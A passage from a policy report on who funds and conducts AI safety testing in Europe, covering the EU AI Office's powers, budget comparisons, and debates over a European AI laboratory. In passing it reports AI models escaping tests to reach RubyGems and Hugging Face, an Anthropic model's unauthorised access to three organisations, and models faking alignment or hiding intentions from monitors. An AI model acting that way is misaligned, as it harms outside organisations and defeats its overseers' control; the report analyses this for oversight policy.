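The agreements also show how few people do this work. Apollo's team at OpenAI and METR's at Anthropic total twelve people. Anthropic wants evaluators to know how tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims during training. It also expects them to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Many people with the right experience work for the developers and often receive shares as part of their pay.

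Companies plan to train more evaluators. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. If they follow through, universities and public institutes could find it harder to hire evaluators, at least until more people are trained. An evaluator that earns much of its income from Anthropic may also hesitate to criticise it.

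AI may ease the shortage of people. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, but is very unsure of this. If AI agents can speed up safety research as well, a small team could run many more experiments, spending on queries some of the money that would otherwise go to salaries. Researchers would still have to choose the questions and check that the agents had not made mistakes or misled them. They would also want the best available models, so a European team would depend on American developers.

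### Can outsiders do large-scale safety research?

OpenAI argues that some safety work is impractical outside the major developers. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to learn how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them. It asked outsiders to review the methods and results instead of repeating the experiment, because it thought few of them had the necessary machines and skills. The reviewers' advice changed the final tests.

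Researchers removed Llama 2's safeguards for less than $200, but making a model stop refusing only releases abilities it already has. Teaching it new and dangerous skills can take far more computing, along with specialised data and people who know how to train large models. OpenAI has a point about that kind of training, although public supercomputers could supply the computing if governments gave safety teams enough time on them.

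A stronger argument for working inside the developers is that the most capable models may do things that weaker ones can't, such as recognising a test or hiding their intentions well, so an outsider who studies last year's open-weight model could miss the most serious problems. Developers also see how a new model changes from week to week and can change its training when they find a fault.

The discovery of emergent misalignment is good evidence against leaving safety research to developers. Outsiders found a serious problem in a leading model using a few thousand training examples, and other outsiders then studied it in tiny models. One case does not prove that results from small models always hold in large ones, but it suggests that researchers can explore cheaply with open-weight models and ask for access to a frontier model once they know what to look for.

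Outsiders can also publish what they find in an open-weight model without asking its developer, and others can repeat the experiment. Inside a company, even a team as independent as METR could not show readers most of its best evidence. Developers have a legitimate interest in withholding details that would help competitors, but they also benefit when embarrassing facts stay hidden. A region that relied entirely on developers' own research would have little chance of telling which kind of information was being withheld.

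Under an export order like the one of 12 June, a French or German evaluator working inside an American company such as Anthropic would also immediately lose access to the restricted models, however generous the company's terms.

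## Who pays for AI safety research and testing in Europe

Britain's AI Security Institute has the money and staff to test models itself but, like METR and Apollo Research, has relied on developers' cooperation. The EU's AI Office has had the legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026, but has fewer people and much less money. Excluding research grants, EU institutions spend roughly €9 million a year on AI safety, about a tenth of what Britain spends.

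### Safety and "trustworthy AI"

European programmes rarely have a budget line for safety. They fund "trustworthy AI", a broader category that also covers privacy, fairness, energy use and tools for complying with the law. Making a hospital's diagnostic software less biased is valuable, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a general-purpose model would deceive its operators.

A narrow count of safety spending includes only money meant mainly for finding, explaining or preventing dangerous behaviour in general-purpose AI. It leaves out other trustworthy-AI projects, and computing time that safety researchers could apply for but that is not reserved for them. Some work is hard to classify, such as robustness research, which tries to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model. The same method may protect both a car's camera and a chatbot.

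### The AI Office, its contractors and its scientific panel

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In July, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026).

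In July 2025 the office also invited bids for contracts, funded by the Digital Europe Programme, to help it assess general-purpose models, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total at €9.08 million in six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million for loss of control over AI. That leaves about €3.5 million for the other three lots, two of which cover harmful manipulation and "sociotechnical" risks.

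The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice requires contractors to work out how each kind of harm could happen and at what point the risk becomes serious. They must also build tests that only the Commission can see. Secrecy is useful because a developer could train its model on published questions, and the model would then score well without being safer.

FAR.AI, a Californian research group, leads the CBRN consortium. It will supply threat models and benchmarks and assess frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), an American group that will write the biological tests, names SaferAI in Paris and GovAI in Britain among the other members. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from the US government. The EU is therefore buying some of its supervisory expertise from groups in the United States, where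 the companies it most needs to supervise are based. This is hard to avoid while so few Europeans know how to test a model for biological risks, though more may learn by working with the Americans.

The AI Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 experts. The European Commission pays them for the tasks it gives them and requires them to be independent of AI providers. The panel can alert the office to a dangerous model, which may lead to an evaluation. The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

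### Horizon Europe and RAISE

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has far more money for AI than the AI Office. In October 2025 the Commission said it planned to raise the programme's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion. This total does not separate safety from other work, so it is unclear how much goes to safety research. One relevant project is the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities and companies that began in 2022, led by CISPA, a German research centre. It works on robustness, privacy and human control of AI, so a narrow count of safety spending would include only part of its budget.

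RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. It mainly helps scientists use AI in fields such as medicine and materials, but it also supports research on AI itself. The Commission has separately set aside €600 million of Horizon money to give researchers more computing power. A safety team could apply for either but would compete with other scientists.

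Safety groups may be missing some of the available money. The LessWrong post urges them to apply for EU funding, which it says often ranges from €500,000 to more than €9 million. Small groups may still struggle to find partners in several countries and handle the paperwork, and they may have to wait a long time for a decision. Bids for the AI Office's contracts were due on 25 August 2025, and SecureBio announced its selection more than five months later.

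### France and Germany

France announced its institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. It coordinates the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government unit that analyses online platforms. Because INESIA is not a separate organisation, France could start quickly with experienced people, but their employers can give them other priorities. France did not announce a separate budget for INESIA, so the cost of its work cannot be added to the spending total.

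At the end of 2025, Germany had no single institute responsible for testing frontier models. Its cybersecurity agency, BSI, studies attacks on AI systems, and German research centres such as CISPA and DFKI do related work.

### Britain's institute and research programmes

Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million in 2025–26 and more than 100 technical staff. By the end of 2025 it had tested over 30 models. It also publishes Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models, so other teams don't have to write their own. In 2024 the science ministry, DSIT, offered £950,000 for outside research to help the institute test models' abilities in chemistry and biology. The EU later offered more than that for its CBRN contract, so its larger disadvantage is its small permanent staff.

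The institute has priority access to the national AI computing resource, which includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. This £225 million machine has 5,448 accelerators, each about as fast as an H100. It could train one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models from the data-filtering experiment in about three hours if all its accelerators ran at the efficiency assumed earlier. Even a small share of it would let a safety team repeat such experiments many times.

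In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The fund began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced about 60 projects in eight countries. Much of the money comes from partners, including the Canadian government, foundations, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (£5.6 million). This arrangement lets companies help pay for research that might embarrass them while an outside institute runs the programme.

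Another British programme, Safeguarded AI, belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research and set aside £59 million for it in 2024. In this approach, people write down precisely what an AI must not do and build a mathematical model of its surroundings. The AI must then prove that its plan obeys the rules within that model, and a simpler program checks the proof. An operator could safely use a very capable AI this way without understanding how it works. But the proof would be reliable only if the model were accurate. If a model of a power grid left out the effect of a heatwave on the cables, a plan with a valid proof could still cause a blackout.

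### Donors and independent groups

Much of the money for independent safety groups comes from a few wealthy donors. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research worldwide. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

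Independent groups in Europe include Apollo Research in London and SaferAI and CeSIA in Paris. Universities in Zurich, Tübingen and Leuven also have safety researchers. Donors can fund a small group or an unusual idea faster than the EU can, but they can stop at any time. The donors Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, so money that does not come from an AI developer may still come from someone with a financial stake in one.

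### Safety spending compared with spending on machines

There is no official figure for the EU's yearly spending on AI safety. If each of the 40 people in the safety unit costs €150,000 a year, the unit costs €6 million. Spreading the €9.08 million of contracts over three years adds about €3 million a year, for a rough total of €9 million.

The Commission puts combined EU and national investment in supercomputers and AI factories at €10 billion for 2021–2027, or about €1.43 billion a year. If the EU pays half, its share is about €714 million a year.

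Britain's institute costs £66 million a year, and ARIA's programme adds about £15 million a year if it lasts four years. The total of about £81 million excludes the Alignment Project, because part of its money comes from the institute and much of the rest is not British public money. In July 2025 the British government planned to invest up to £2 billion in public computing by 2030, or up to £400 million a year over five years.

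Funding for AI safety and for computing is easier to compare in Canada. In its 2024 budget, the government promised C$50 million for a safety institute and C$2 billion for AI computing, both over five years.

| | Safety, per year | Public AI computing, per year | Safety as a share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | €9 million | €714 million | 1.3% |
| United Kingdom | £81 million | £400 million | 20% |
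| Canada | C$10 million | C$400 million | 2.5% |

These are estimates based on budgets and plans, not audited spending. Some of the machines also serve other sciences, so the ratios to AI computing alone would be higher. Counting all 140 people in the AI Office as safety staff would raise the EU's ratio to 3.4%, still far below Britain's.

The largest uncertainty is how much Horizon Europe spends on safety research proper. To match Britain's 20%, it would have to spend about €134 million a year, which is more than the RAISE pilot's entire budget but less than 5% of the programme's planned AI spending. It probably spends much less, but the Commission could show the actual amount by reporting safety research separately.

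The EU's ratio of safety spending to infrastructure spending could also fall. If EuroHPC buys €1 billion of computing time from the gigafactories over five years, annual infrastructure spending will rise by €200 million. Annual safety spending would have to rise by about €2.5 million to keep the ratio at 1.3%. Adding about 17 people to the safety unit would raise it by that much, and the posts planned for 2027 might cover that many.

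US spending is harder to compare. Congress has given the federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, only about $10 million a year, but military and scientific agencies also fund safety research. American developers employ many safety researchers, but keep their safety budgets mostly secret. In early 2025, China formed an association of existing universities and institutes to work on AI safety, but it has not published a comparable budget.

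### How an EU evaluation would run

Testers need access to a developer's training records as well as funding, and the AI Act gives the Commission several ways to press for it if the developer refuses. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office would normally begin by demanding documents, such as technical descriptions and test results. If these are not enough, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its tests and safeguards.

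*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the European Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it. The Commission does this by issuing a decision that sets a deadline and states what the developer must provide. Evaluators can also demand to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running. Their access can include all the access that the developer's own employees have, which is more than OpenAI gave Transluce.

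The regulation also addresses ways a developer might formally comply but still hinder the test. The Commission can set a minimum speed for the service, since an evaluator who gets ten answers an hour cannot test much. It can also require the developer to turn off logging, so that the company doesn't learn which questions the testers asked. This would make it harder to fix only the faults the evaluator was looking for.

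If the evaluation finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. In an extreme case, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Christoph compares this with EU competition cases, where companies often change their behaviour to end an investigation.

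Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. If there appears to be a breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market.

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, this could exceed €9 billion. Christoph puts the maximum for refusing access at 1%, but the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the 3% maximum to such refusals too.

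Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that developers still largely decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they can stop testing. She wants a public list of these choices so that developers have to disclose and defend them. Hungary has proposed stationing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which would let officials watch developers make these decisions.

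### Whether the AI Office has enough people and machines

METR's assessment of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's work. If half of the AI Office's 40 safety staff worked only on evaluations for 44 weeks a year, they could complete about 30 of that size each year. The real number would be much lower because METR studied one main question with a cooperative company, while the AI Office may face lawyers who challenge every request. Its staff also have to read reports from dozens of developers and prepare evidence that will stand up in court.

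The office could therefore probably manage a few serious evaluations a year, but not continuously monitor every frontier developer. The Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups also ask the EU to check what developers report about their computing use and test results, in an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Without such checks, the Act's strictest duties depend largely on what companies say about themselves.

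Outside experts can help, but the best qualified may have conflicts of interest. When the European Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI would therefore count against Apollo, even though the work gives it some of the experience the Commission needs. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts with such contracts, so the Commission will have to decide how much independence to give up for expertise.

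Computing power is a smaller problem, because the developer normally supplies it. If the Commission obtained the weights of a trillion-parameter model and wanted to run it independently, 16 accelerators would be enough for many tests, and JUPITER has about 1,500 times that capacity. Keeping the weights safe from spies would be harder, which is a good reason to inspect them on the developer's premises.

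The AI Act can overcome a company's reluctance to give the AI Office access to a model, but it cannot remove a conflict with American law. If the AI Office had demanded access to Fable 5 during the June export order, Anthropic would have had to disobey either the US government or the EU.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

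In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

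On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could begin in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. So far, it has not announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine against either company.

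This is slow compared with AI development. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). But the AI Office had held its powers for only four months, and it needs good evidence before it accuses a company. The Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of gaining similar powers in 2023, but none of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

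### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The companies' best defence is probably that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer places a model on the market. This exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. A company can argue that an agent's escape from a closed test is not such a trial.

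In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the AI Act as product legislation. The Act's main concepts concern products that companies sell or put into service, so he sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

The Commission replies that developers of the most advanced models must manage serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act supports this view, because it requires these developers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale or use. If the research exemption covered everything before release, the reference to development would have little effect. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during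 internal research.

The Commission's case is stronger for a model that customers already use than for an unreleased one. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI would find it harder to claim that the whole incident was pre-release research.

Failure to report an incident may be easier to prove than poor risk assessment. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report after its models escaped from a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August 2026, after both the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a failure continued after that date.

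Even a clear win might not prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had shut down the model in question and moved to another. He suggests that regulators could require limits on internet access until the company fixes its safety problems. This would address how these agents reached other organisations, whichever model the company used next.

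If the companies' reading of the law prevails, a developer could use its most dangerous model internally for months without being subject to the AI Office's authority, as long as it did not sell that model in the EU. Parliament and the Council would have to change the law to fix this, because giving the office more staff would not extend its authority.

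## Would more European AI investment make AI safer?

On 2 December 2026 seven governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Poland, launched a non-profit AI laboratory together with the European Commission. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) has starting money of more than €1 billion. Its founders want it to keep AI talent in Europe, make scientific breakthroughs and produce new startups, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. Anyone who expects such investment to make AI safer as well has to rely on some of these five premises:

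1. A lack of computing holds back European safety research.
2. New public computing would reach safety researchers.
3. A European frontier developer would be safer than a foreign one, or easier to supervise.
4. Europe needs AI capability of its own to influence international rules.
5. These gains outweigh the harm of adding a competitor to a race.

The premises justify different kinds of spending. If researchers lack computing power, that is a reason to buy them machines, but it is not by itself a reason to pay for a European frontier model.

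### Does a lack of computing hold back safety research?

Most academics in the 2024 survey had no budget for cloud computing, which rules out experiments such as training a model on filtered data. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that computing power also attracts researchers. Many academics have moved to companies because they could not test their ideas at scale in universities. The report found that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still worked there, while more than 13% had left for the United States.

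Much good safety research needs little computing power, as the discovery of emergent misalignment showed. More computing power in Europe also would not give outside researchers access to a developer's internal records.

Supporters can reply that AI agents let a small team use far more computing than before. But a team that rents American agents by the query needs a query budget rather than a supercomputer.

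The premise is therefore true of experiments that train new models and of tools for looking inside very large ones. For most other safety work, people and access are scarcer.

### Would new computing reach safety researchers?

Europe is adding computing capacity. The Associated Press reported that the seven gigafactories would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network. The countries behind EFAI plan to give it 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 accelerators running continuously, or nearly half of JUPITER if each is as fast as an H100. Gülen (2025) reported in *EU launches €107M RAISE virtual institute to accelerate AI-driven science* that RAISE, the EU's pilot institute for AI in science, comes with €600 million for access to gigafactories and €75 million to train researchers.

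Most of this investment is not reserved for safety researchers. EuroHPC sets aside no gigafactory time for them, and RAISE mainly helps scientists in other fields use AI. A committee that ranks applications by scientific or commercial promise may well prefer a new battery material to a study of how models deceive people.

Safety research is such a small field that even a small share of computing time would help it considerably. One percent of EFAI's planned hours would be enough to train about 60 models a year of the size used in the data-filtering experiment. Governments could reserve that share for safety research with a one-line rule and leave almost as much for other users. Without such a rule, there is little assurance that safety researchers would get it.

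### Would a European developer be safer?

A European developer would be easier to inspect. Its staff, servers and records would be within reach of the AI Office, and no American export order could forbid it to cooperate. A publicly owned laboratory could also accept stricter duties than the law requires, since it would not have to make a profit.

There is little evidence that a European company would build safer models. The AI Act already covers foreign developers that sell in the EU, and Mistral was slower than several American competitors to publish a safety framework. Governments may also regulate a national champion less strictly. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act, while Mistral and Aleph Alpha were lobbying against such rules. The EU adopted binding rules anyway, but it might not have done so if a more valuable company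 had been at stake.

Supporters of a public laboratory can fairly answer that they are not proposing another Mistral. But the safety would then come from the laboratory's rules. An American or Japanese laboratory with the same rules would be just as safe, and the main benefit of a European location would be easier inspection.

### Does influence over the rules require European models?

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* argues that a region needs the technical capacity to develop and evaluate frontier systems independently if it wants to shape global rules. If a serious accident led governments to negotiate limits on AI, Europe's influence would depend partly on the expertise and investment it could offer. Its negotiators would be in a weak position if they relied on American companies to tell them what is technically possible.

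Yet the EU has already had considerable influence without a frontier developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its Code of Practice, probably because they want to sell to the EU's 450 million people. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models without building any. These cases suggest that a large market and good testers matter more for influence than building a frontier model.

The best reply is that testing and building are hard to separate. Engineers who have trained a large model know where problems arise and which of a developer's excuses are plausible. They could also help check whether countries are keeping an international agreement. The Centre suggests that Europe supply the tools for this, including logs that nobody can secretly alter and ways to track AI chips. But a team can learn a lot from training a model well behind the frontier, as Mistral and the Swiss developers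 of Apertus have done. Europe needs people with that experience, and developing them would take much less than building a competitor to OpenAI.

### Would Europe make the race worse?

At the end of the Paris conference where EFAI began, Macron said that Europeans were "clearly convinced that we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Many safety researchers would prefer no race, because a developer that fears losing has a reason to skip tests.

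Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in the model has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus precautions wins. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that hurts everyone. Extra teams can increase the danger, especially when skipping precautions matters more than skill for winning. Hostility between teams also increases it. So does knowing exactly how far the others have got, because a team that sees a rival close behind is tempted to drop more precautions.

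The model treats the race as a single contest with one winner, but real AI development may not work that way. It still helps explain why Europe has probably not made the race much worse so far. Mistral Large 4 is so far behind the leading American systems that OpenAI has no need to skip a safety test to stay ahead of it.

A stronger European developer would give Europe more bargaining power and more insight into the most capable systems, but it would also put more pressure on its competitors. A developer too weak to add to that pressure would provide little of either benefit. If the stronger developer released its weights, as Mistral does, it would also help other competitors catch up.

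More European AI investment would lower the risk of an AI disaster only if the safety research that came with it removed more risk than the extra competition added. Let *R* be the risk without the investment. If competition raises it by a fraction *r*, and the research then cuts it by a fraction *s*, the new risk is *R*(1 + *r*)(1 − *s*), which is lower than *R* only if *s* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*). For example, if competition raised the risk by 5%, the research would have to cut it by more than 4.8%. Nobody has measured *r* or *s*.

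Money spent only on safety research keeps *r* close to zero, so nearly any useful result is a gain. But *r* may not be exactly zero. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and later made chatbots good enough to sell.

Supporters of a European laboratory have two decent replies. The race already has several American and Chinese competitors, so one more may change little. And a laboratory could work on methods that companies neglect instead of copying them. Juijn and colleagues make the second argument, saying that companies mostly imitate one another and are therefore likely to make the same mistakes. Working on neglected methods would reduce the harm if the laboratory's managers resisted turning a promising one into a competing product, which is harder when a president promises to win the race.

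### Five strategies

**Building frontier models at home.** Advocates of this strategy think Europe will remain dependent until it can make the best models itself. Pataki and Reddel warn in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up will cost more the longer the EU delays. Germany's innovation agency SPRIND has put €125 million into its competition for new developers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026). SPRIND hopes for three frontier laboratories and invites researchers to "leapfrog the state of the art". They will need to, because €125 million is only about 5–14% of the projected cost of training one frontier model in late 2027. Mistral, Airbus and BMW are among eight companies that pledged to speed up AI development in Europe, with projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews'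 *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026).

Nick Moës, who heads the non-profit The Future Society and sits on the Commission's scientific panel, set out a strategy for keeping Europe free to choose, switch and negotiate in an interview, World Summit AI's *Europe's Real AI Sovereignty Playbook* (2026). He wants Europe to be able to refuse bad terms, not to build everything itself. Being able to refuse takes tested fallbacks, several suppliers in different countries, and European models close enough to the frontier to preserve expertise.

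Moës warns that competitiveness, security and resilience can conflict. The German translation company DeepL, for example, moved some of its processing to Amazon's cloud in May 2026 because no European provider had the same global reach. He also rejects the idea that Europe should compete by deregulating, since this would remove conditions on powerful foreign suppliers. He sees a better opening in dependable AI for hospitals, banks and public services, and in tools that prove where and how a model ran. He calls this work "very underfunded". He draws a comparison with solar power, where the research pioneers did not always go on to lead the industry. Europe lost out there when China took over most of the manufacturing.

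The case for specialising in safety science and testing is that the whole world underfunds safety research, so Europe could lead in it for far less than a frontier model costs. The Centre for Future Generations makes some of the best arguments for this, although it wants Europe to adopt all twenty of the policies it recommends and warns against choosing only some of them. It selected the twenty from more than forty because they should work in five different futures, from a slowdown in AI progress to systems that automate their own improvement. Basic safety science and research to protect open models against misuse are among the six it considers most urgent. Britain comes closest to specialising in practice.

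**Pooling effort with other middle powers.** The Centre proposes a coalition with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, which it calls "bridge powers" because they stand between the United States and China. Moës wants a similar international network with the EU at its centre. Members could share the cost of machines and testing, and a supplier that cut off one of them would risk losing them all as customers. But these countries also compete with one another, and most have their own companies to protect.

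Some critics reject the race for scale itself. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future, who criticised the conditions that investors attached to InvestAI, also complains that the Commission's choice of gigafactories was even less transparent than its lawmaking. These critics first want to settle who decides what AI is for and who benefits from it.

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for suspicion in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, where they compare companies that sell "sovereign" AI to governments with the foreign oil companies whose concessions in the 20th-century Middle East gave them control over land and production. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies were buying a resource and the AI companies are selling one. But it is a useful warning for EFAI, whose founding partners include the American chip company AMD. Yew and colleagues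 recommend measuring how much technology a supplier passes on.

Such a programme would fund projects like the confidential translation system in Ticino and judge them by how useful they are to the public. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), a plan by independent experts, has sharply different priorities. It concentrates on economic strength, protection against AI-enabled shocks and robust institutions. It describes the environment and the distribution of AI's gains as important but does not cover either.

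The holders of these strategies rarely discuss all five premises, so some entries in this table follow from what they propose.

| Strategy | Computing holds back safety research | New computing would reach safety researchers | A European developer would be safer or easier to supervise | Influence requires capability | Gains outweigh the racing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build frontier models at home | Yes | Assumed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
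| Choose, switch and negotiate | Partly | Not essential | Partly: useful mainly as an alternative | Yes, near the frontier | Yes, if Europe does not try to lead |
| Specialise in safety | For some work | Only with reserved time | Not essential | Yes, but mainly the ability to test | Hardly arises |
| Pool with middle powers | Yes | Depends on the agreement | Only under joint control | Yes | Yes, if one project replaces several |
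| Reject the race | No: purpose and control matter more | Doubtful | No | No | No |

A government can combine some of these approaches. Testing skills help a buyer choose between suppliers, and a coalition could specialise in safety. The main conflict is between building at the frontier and rejecting the race, because frontier development uses most of the money, and people who reject the race think it shouldn't.

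### The "CERN for AI"

CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva where European countries share machines that none could afford alone. In July 2024 von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council to pool resources in a similar way. The Centre for Future Generations published its first detailed proposal on 4 September 2024, according to SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*. The cost estimate by Juijn and colleagues covers three years and uses 2024 prices.

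| Item | Main assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 200,000 Nvidia GB200 "superchips" at about €65,000 | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 470 megawatts at €14 million each | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between chips | A mark-up on the price of the chips | €5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion |
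| Maintenance and administration | A fixed sum | €1 billion |
| **Total** | | **€31.5 billion** |

Each superchip contains two accelerators. If each accelerator equals 2.5 H100s, the laboratory would have about a million H100-equivalents, compared with 600,000 for all seven gigafactories at their minimum size. Juijn and colleagues want to put the machines on no more than five campuses, because training slows when chips are far apart.

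The €24.5 billion budget for chips, connections and buildings was meant to let the laboratory match the leading companies by 2026. If the cost of keeping up doubles every year, which is the lower end of Woodward and Rogoyski's range, a laboratory aiming for 2028 would need nearly €100 billion for the same items.

The comparison with CERN also fails because AI hardware has to be replaced more often. CERN's largest collider has been running since 2008, while the Centre expects AI chips to last about four years. Replacing the chips and connections that often, together with staff and running costs, would cost about €6.8 billion a year. That is slightly more than António Costa's budget plan would give the EU's whole Digital Leadership programme.

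#### What the laboratory would do

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025, turned the idea into a plan for an institution that would "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up useful applications. The institution would reserve at least 25% of both its staff spending and its computing for foundational research, because money might otherwise go towards quick commercial results.

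On the original budget, 25% would be about €2.6 billion a year, nearly 300 times what EU institutions spend on AI safety outside research grants. Not all of it would be safety research in the narrow sense. The category includes work on looking inside models and on mathematical limits to their behaviour, but also work on making them reason better and invent fewer facts. Better reasoning would make a model more capable, and perhaps more dangerous.

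Most of the other 75% would go to building large models, applying them and developing hardware. The 2024 report advised against trying to beat American companies at their own methods. But the 2025 plan also calls for a laboratory that could "one day responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities". If that laboratory succeeded, it would be another competitor.

The plan borrows from ARPA, the American defence agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would get three months to work out and defend an ambitious idea, then five to seven years and great freedom to pursue it. One success in ten programmes would be enough. Many programmes would fund work at universities and companies across Europe, while others would employ their own teams at a central site.

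#### Security and control

Programmes would fall into two security levels. Work that could help attackers, such as research on AI for hacking, would normally stay with in-house teams and have few outside partners. The laboratory would publish the weights of its safer models, license more dangerous ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous ones only on its own machines. This answers part of the objection to open weights. But someone would have to decide when a model is too dangerous to publish, and companies that want the model would press for publication.

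Representatives of the member countries would form the governing board. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on building and releasing models. The plan also provides for whistleblower protection and public assessments of model safety, including for models still in training. A separate document would set out in advance how the laboratory would tighten its own oversight as its models became more capable.

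These safeguards go further than those of most companies, but the member countries would still make the final decisions. Politicians who had spent €30 billion would be under great pressure to show results, and the expert boards could only warn them. A board with the power to stop a training run would be a stronger safeguard, but it would reduce democratic control.

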